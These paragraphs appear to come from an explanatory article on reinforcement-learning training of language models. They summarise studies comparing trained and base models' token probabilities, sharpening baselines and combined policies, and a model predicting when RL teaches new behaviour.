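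Each token the trained model chose was probably still plausible under the base model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined positions where a trained model and a base model differed strongly. With one training recipe, the base model gave a probability below 1% to only about 5% of the trained model's preferred tokens, and with another, to almost none. The new behaviour therefore lies mostly in long combinations of individually plausible tokens, which an evaluator can miss by checking tokens one at a time.

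Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce the gain by sharpening the base model, raising the probabilities of its responses to the fourth power and rescaling, but this gave no consistent gain on the competition problems. This is evidence against the idea that training only sharpens, but not against conditioning, because sharpening favours likely responses whether or not they are correct. With 256 attempts, the combined policy solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so much of the accuracy gain was possible with less loss of coverage. But the combined policy runs both models at every token, so this comparison doesn't hold compute equal.

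*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* predicts a run's outcome by estimating how many groups of attempts will contain a success that uses the new behaviour. When that number was below a threshold, training strengthened what the model already did. Above the threshold, the model learned the new behaviour and applied it across different rules. Suppose a decisive kind of critique has a probability of one in 10,000, and a run has 100 steps, each with 64 groups of 16 critiques. At the starting rate, about 10 of the 6,400 groups will contain such a critique. It is unknown whether 10 is enough, because the experiments used a small artificial world and the researchers have not yet been able to repeat them on a pretrained language model.
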